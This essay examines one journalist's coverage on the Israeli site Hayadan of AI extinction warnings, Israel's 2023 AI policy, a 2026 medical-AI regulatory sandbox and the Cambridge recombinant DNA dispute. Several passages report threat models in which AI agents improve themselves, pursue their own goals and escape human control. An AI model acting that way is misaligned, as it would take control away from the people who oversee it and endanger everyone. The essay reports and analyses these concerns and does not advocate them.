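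Denning's warning about danger holds even if he is wrong about AGI. He thinks networks of AI agents could cause severe problems without reaching human-level intelligence, and he regards this as a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. The break-in at Hugging Face is an early example of the kind of problem he means. He also doubts that people can reliably align machines that cannot infer what people leave unsaid, such as the apprentice's unstated wish to keep the floor dry.

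Blizovsky softens the publisher's version. The announcement's headline attributes a statement to a "prominent computer scientist", which Blizovsky turns into a question. Denning says that larger models will not acquire human culture, while the Hebrew summary says only that larger models and more computing power will not necessarily lead to AGI. The article's social media text adds that this is a book's thesis, not an experimental finding that AGI is impossible.

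This caution does not show that Blizovsky disagrees with Denning, because Hayadan attaches similar warnings to articles on many subjects. In the same month, one summary under his name included the warning that new findings about gamma rays "don't prove that dark matter is responsible", and another described what a study of nerve cells did not prove. The warning was especially useful in Denning's case, because a publisher announcing a provocative book has little reason to include one.

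### The extinction warnings

Blizovsky's earlier reports on AI danger are less careful. Between 31 January and 4 June 2023, the AI category on Hayadan listed 25 items, 16 of them under his name. Only two of the 16 covered that spring's warnings about AI. Most of the others were about products, chips and new research.

The summary of the first, dated 31 March, gives the pause letter's main demand correctly and quotes its condition that developers be confident the risks are manageable. The second, dated 31 May, apparently concerns the extinction statement, but its English summary omits the word "extinction". According to the summary, Sam Altman and others called for careful research and caution, and their letter stressed international cooperation. The extinction statement is a single sentence and mentions none of these. A reader of the summary would have taken the statement for a routine appeal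 for responsible development.

More warnings came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that what it and its rival OpenAI were competing to create could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on controlling future AI systems, supported him within minutes and put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Shulman describes two ways such people think this could happen: an engineered virus, which a Hayadan reader had raised in 2023, and AI agents that improve themselves and come to pursue their own goals. Estimates like Hubinger's are judgements rather than measurements, but they are newsworthy when they come from the people building the systems.

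People and Computers, Blizovsky's former employer, reported this news in Hebrew on 10 September, in Gali Fialkov's (2026) *חוקרי אנת'רופיק ו-OpenAI מזהירים מאובדן שליטה קטסטרופלי ובלתי הפיך* ("Anthropic and OpenAI researchers warn of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control"). A week later the group published "The sorcerer's apprentice and the AI race", an opinion piece by Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute. She discussed an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist warned of systems smarter than people in important fields, including the development of the next AI systems. Her piece came out two months before Zilberstein's reference to the apprentice's broom appeared on Hayadan.

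Searches of Hayadan found no report on the September warnings and no signed editorial by Blizovsky on the dangers of AI, though the site is large and the searches may well have missed something. Blizovsky did report in October on a talk by Roey Tsezana about the dangers of autonomous AI.

Blizovsky is more open about his own views on climate. In the summer of 2026 he covered a Knesset debate in which speakers confused climate engineering with a conspiracy theory about spraying from aircraft. In his summary, he calls climate engineering "a real, dangerous, and controversial field of research" that justifies regulation, without attributing that judgement to anyone else.

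## Reporting on AI regulation and government policy

Israel has had an official policy on AI regulation since December 2023, when Ofir Akunis, the minister of innovation, science and technology, adopted a paper that his ministry had prepared with the Ministry of Justice. Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence* summarises the paper. The article is a usable account of what the ministries promised, but it doesn't help readers judge whether they could deliver it.

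### What the 2023 policy asks of regulators

The main choice in the policy is to have each field's regulator make the rules for AI (sectoral regulation) instead of passing a single law for all uses (horizontal regulation). A bank that used AI to decide on loans would answer to the banking supervisor, and a hospital that used it to read scans would answer to the Ministry of Health.

Hayadan lists four further instructions for regulators. They should follow the rules of developed countries and international organisations as far as they can. They should assess the risk of each use and fit the rules to it. They should use flexible tools, such as technical standards, self-regulation and experiments, and involve industry, academics, civil society and the public.

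Each regulator also has to map how the organisations it supervises use AI, what could go wrong, and "the possible torturers". The last item is a translation error, and the Hebrew was probably *ma'anim*, "responses", which has the same letters as a word for torturers.

A government knowledge and coordination centre would advise on regulation, data policy, ethics and international cooperation. A steering committee would guide its work and recommend a national AI strategy to the minister.

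The ethical principles come, with slight changes, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Hayadan runs two of them together. *Israel's New AI Policy*, a primer from the Israel Tech Policy Institute, separates all six:

- Responsible use of AI should encourage growth, sustainable development, social welfare and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- AI should respect fundamental rights and public interests.
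- It should treat people equally and avoid bias and wrongful discrimination.
- People should receive notice and transparency about AI systems.
- Systems should be reliable, secure and safe throughout their life cycle.
- Developers, operators and users should take responsibility for how systems work.

The primer describes some of these, such as the first, as goals rather than ethical principles. The list has no order of priority, so an official could cite national leadership in innovation to approve a doubtful product, or safety to stop it.

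In Hayadan's article, Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, explains why the government preferred to move gradually and in step with other countries. He did not want to create barriers that would keep new products from the Israeli public or restrict Israeli industry. According to an analysis published by IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, high technology contributes 18 per cent of Israel's GDP and half its exports. A local AI law might force companies to meet one set of rules at home and others abroad, which is a good reason for a small exporting country to wait.

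Sectoral regulation fits some risks better than others. A banking supervisor can recognize unfair lending, but no single regulator is responsible for a general-purpose language model that writes code, advises patients and drafts contracts, or for the possibility that people lose control of such a system. The policy gives regulators seven challenges to consider: discrimination, human involvement, explainability, disclosure, reliability and safety, responsibility, and privacy. "Safety" could be stretched to cover loss of control, but Hayadan's account, which came half a year after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, doesn't mention loss of control or extinction by name.

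### What Hayadan's readers missed

The article is thin as journalism. It follows the ministries' announcement in substance and tone, and it quotes only Akunis and Levin, who were both promoting the policy, with no comment from outside lawyers, researchers or companies. Akunis calls the staff work behind the policy comprehensive and professional, and Levin calls the report a significant milestone. One reader commented that they understood none of the jargon, which was a fair complaint.

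The institute's primer is much more useful on whether the policy would work. It approves of flexibility in a field that changes so quickly, but names several drawbacks:

- The recommendations do not bind regulators.
- They cover only the private sector, although government use of AI can have far-reaching consequences. A separate committee was dealing with the public service.
- The knowledge centre, on which the whole arrangement depends, had hardly begun to hire staff, and the government had not yet allocated the money it needed.
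- Soft rules may suit a time of uncertainty, but Israel should not rely on them in the long term.

In February 2023 the government authorised up to 500 million shekels for its national AI programme until 2026, far less than the 10 billion and 5.26 billion that two expert reports had recommended in 2020. These sums were for AI as a whole, including research and a supercomputing centre, so they do not show what regulation alone would have cost. They do suggest that the government was more willing to commission plans than to fund them.

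IAPP's analysis is harsher. It says the knowledge centre would have no power to decide or enforce anything, and that most existing regulators might lack the skills to write AI guidance, let alone enforce it. Some might avoid enforcement altogether because no statute specifically authorises it. The analysis predicts that contracts with foreign customers will do more for responsible AI in Israel than the policy, which it describes as "likely to exert only a marginal impact". This forecast dates from the policy's first months, when the war made funding especially uncertain.

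A Hayadan reader would have learned what regulators were supposed to do, but not that they were free to ignore it. A careful reader could have worked out that the cabinet had not yet adopted the policy, because Akunis said he still intended to seek a government decision adopting it. It was harder to guess that the policy covered only the private sector, because the article says the knowledge centre will also deal with the use of AI in the public sector. Some of the primer's information was newer than the announcement, but the policy document itself was non-binding and limited in scope, and Hayadan could probably have learned both facts by calling an independent lawyer.

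In 2026 individual ministries were still making rules for their own fields. In June, for example, the Ministry of Health blocked outside AI tools on government hospital computers for fear of exposing sensitive information, according to the Ynet report *מחשש לחשיפת מידע רגיש* ("Fear of exposing sensitive information") (Hadar, 2026). None of the 49 items on Hayadan's *Avi Blizovsky* page that July was about the European Union's AI Act.

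### The trial of autonomous medical AI

The 2023 policy recommended regulatory sandboxes, among other experimental tools. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a product may operate under relaxed or special rules. On 9 July 2026 the Ministry of Health and the Israel Innovation Authority, the government body that funds technology companies, announced a sandbox for medical AI. Blizovsky reported the announcement three days later.

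According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Launch of One of the First Regulatory Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sandbox is for products that do not fit existing rules. Companies test their systems in hospitals under the guidance of the two bodies, without waiting for new legislation. The officials identify rules that block such products, check whether the systems are safe and effective, and work out how the products could be approved in future.

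The first three companies want to automate different amounts of a doctor's work. Pulsenmore makes an ultrasound device that pregnant women use at home. Its trial at Beilinson Hospital is meant to create a route to approval for AI that makes clinical decisions without a doctor interpreting every routine scan.

Cordio's system, at Ichilov Hospital in Tel Aviv, is for people with heart failure. It analyses their voices, questionnaires, medical records, and phone and smartwatch data for early signs that they are getting worse. It can recommend a change in medication, but only within a protocol that the patient's doctor has set.

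At the two Hadassah hospitals in Jerusalem, Simahook's system guides staff who are not ultrasound specialists as they estimate a fetus's weight. A person still performs the examination, so Blizovsky's headline question, whether an algorithm can decide without a doctor, applies mainly to the first trial and partly to the second.

Blizovsky's article is better journalism than the one on the 2023 policy. Russ's news agency report, *Israel Launches Regulatory Sandbox to Test Autonomous Medical AI Systems* (2026), begins with the launch and then quotes the ministry's director general on bringing innovation to patients safely. Blizovsky begins by asking who is responsible when an AI decides that no doctor needs to see a scan. He also raises missed findings and updates to systems already in use, two problems absent from the authority's English announcement.

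Blizovsky's main test is whether the algorithm, besides being right in most cases, can detect when it has too little information and must hand the decision to a doctor. Hayadan's English summary breaks off at "whether it knows when it is not", so English readers could take the test to be whether the system can detect that its answer is wrong. The Hebrew version makes more sense, because a system that could detect a wrong answer could give a different one, but it can detect a blurred image and refer the case to a doctor without having the right answer.

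Being right in most cases is not enough for a system that checks medical scans. Suppose 10 of 1,000 routine scans show a problem. A system that called every scan normal would be right 99 per cent of the time and would miss all ten. Now suppose a better system clears 800 scans and passes 200 to a doctor, including nine of the ten. Doctors then check a fifth of the scans, and one problem is missed. The system could catch the tenth by passing on more scans, but passing on all of them would save doctors no time. Regulators have to decide how many missed cases are acceptable, and they cannot do that from overall accuracy alone.

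Zilberstein advised planning for failure, and handing doubtful cases to doctors is one way to do that, but it works only when the system flags them as doubtful. It misses the dangerous cases, in which the system wrongly clears a scan with high confidence. To find out how often that happens, doctors would have to read a sample of the cleared scans as well as the ones passed to them, and repeat the check after each major update.

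Hayadan's *A new proposal* presents a different way to regulate medical AI. David Blumenthal, a physician at Harvard, thinks legislators should test these systems as if they were doctors. The article illustrates the danger with Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients and was limited mainly by time. A doctor sees at most a few dozen people a day, while one AI could advise millions and repeat the same mistake with each of them. Shipman killed deliberately, so he is an odd comparison for a software flaw, but the point about scale is right.

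It also exposes a weakness in Blumenthal's proposal. Examiners leave many abilities untested, such as noticing that a patient has collapsed, because they can assume a human candidate has them. They cannot assume this of software, which may pass the written questions and still fail in ways no doctor would. A hospital trial is more likely to reveal such failures, though a small trial could easily miss a rare one.

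The organisers of the sandbox are not neutral, however. The Innovation Authority supports the trials through its Pilot Fund and hopes they will make Israeli health companies more competitive abroad. The Ministry of Health has to protect patients while working alongside the same companies. These conflicts are hard to avoid, since nobody can write good rules for a new device without help from the people who built it. But they are a reason for independent doctors to see the results.

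### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Two days before the sandbox report, Blizovsky (2026) published *אמריקה במבחנה 7* ("America in a Test Tube 7"), the seventh of his eight articles for the 250th anniversary of the United States. It describes an older dispute about who should set the rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. The researchers themselves had warned of possible risks, but in 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the work, demanded that scientists not decide alone.

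The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was an old enemy of Harvard. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes his warning that "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". At the city council's request, Harvard and MIT suspended experiments at P-3, the second-highest of four containment levels, while a board of eight citizens studied the question. The following February the council overrode Vellucci and let the research resume under standards only slightly stricter than the federal guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls the result the first law in the country to regulate recombinant DNA research.

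Hayadan's English summary concludes that "innovation, safety, and democracy need not be at odds". The history partly supports this. The pause lasted months, the citizens' board did not ban the work, and according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the resulting policies helped make Cambridge a world capital of biotechnology. But with both Harvard and MIT, the city had a good chance of becoming one anyway. And because the new rules were only slightly stricter than the old ones, the case is little help in predicting what happens when citizens want something that would greatly burden researchers.

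In the summary beneath his headline, Blizovsky writes that the confrontation still resonates in the age of gene editing, artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. The idea may not be his own, since he based the first article in the series on a special issue of the journal *Science*, and the Rice University article draws the same parallel for the same anniversary.

The parallel is closest on who takes part. It is weaker on enforcement, because the Cambridge council could pass a law binding every laboratory in the city, whereas AI companies can train their models elsewhere, so no city has comparable power over them.

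The medical sandbox is a more manageable case, because the Ministry of Health has power over what hospitals use. Under the 2023 policy, regulators were supposed to involve the public, but the Israel Innovation Authority describes the sandbox as a collaboration between industry, the healthcare system and the regulator. A board on the Cambridge model would also have included some of the pregnant women and heart patients who are meant to rely on these systems at home.
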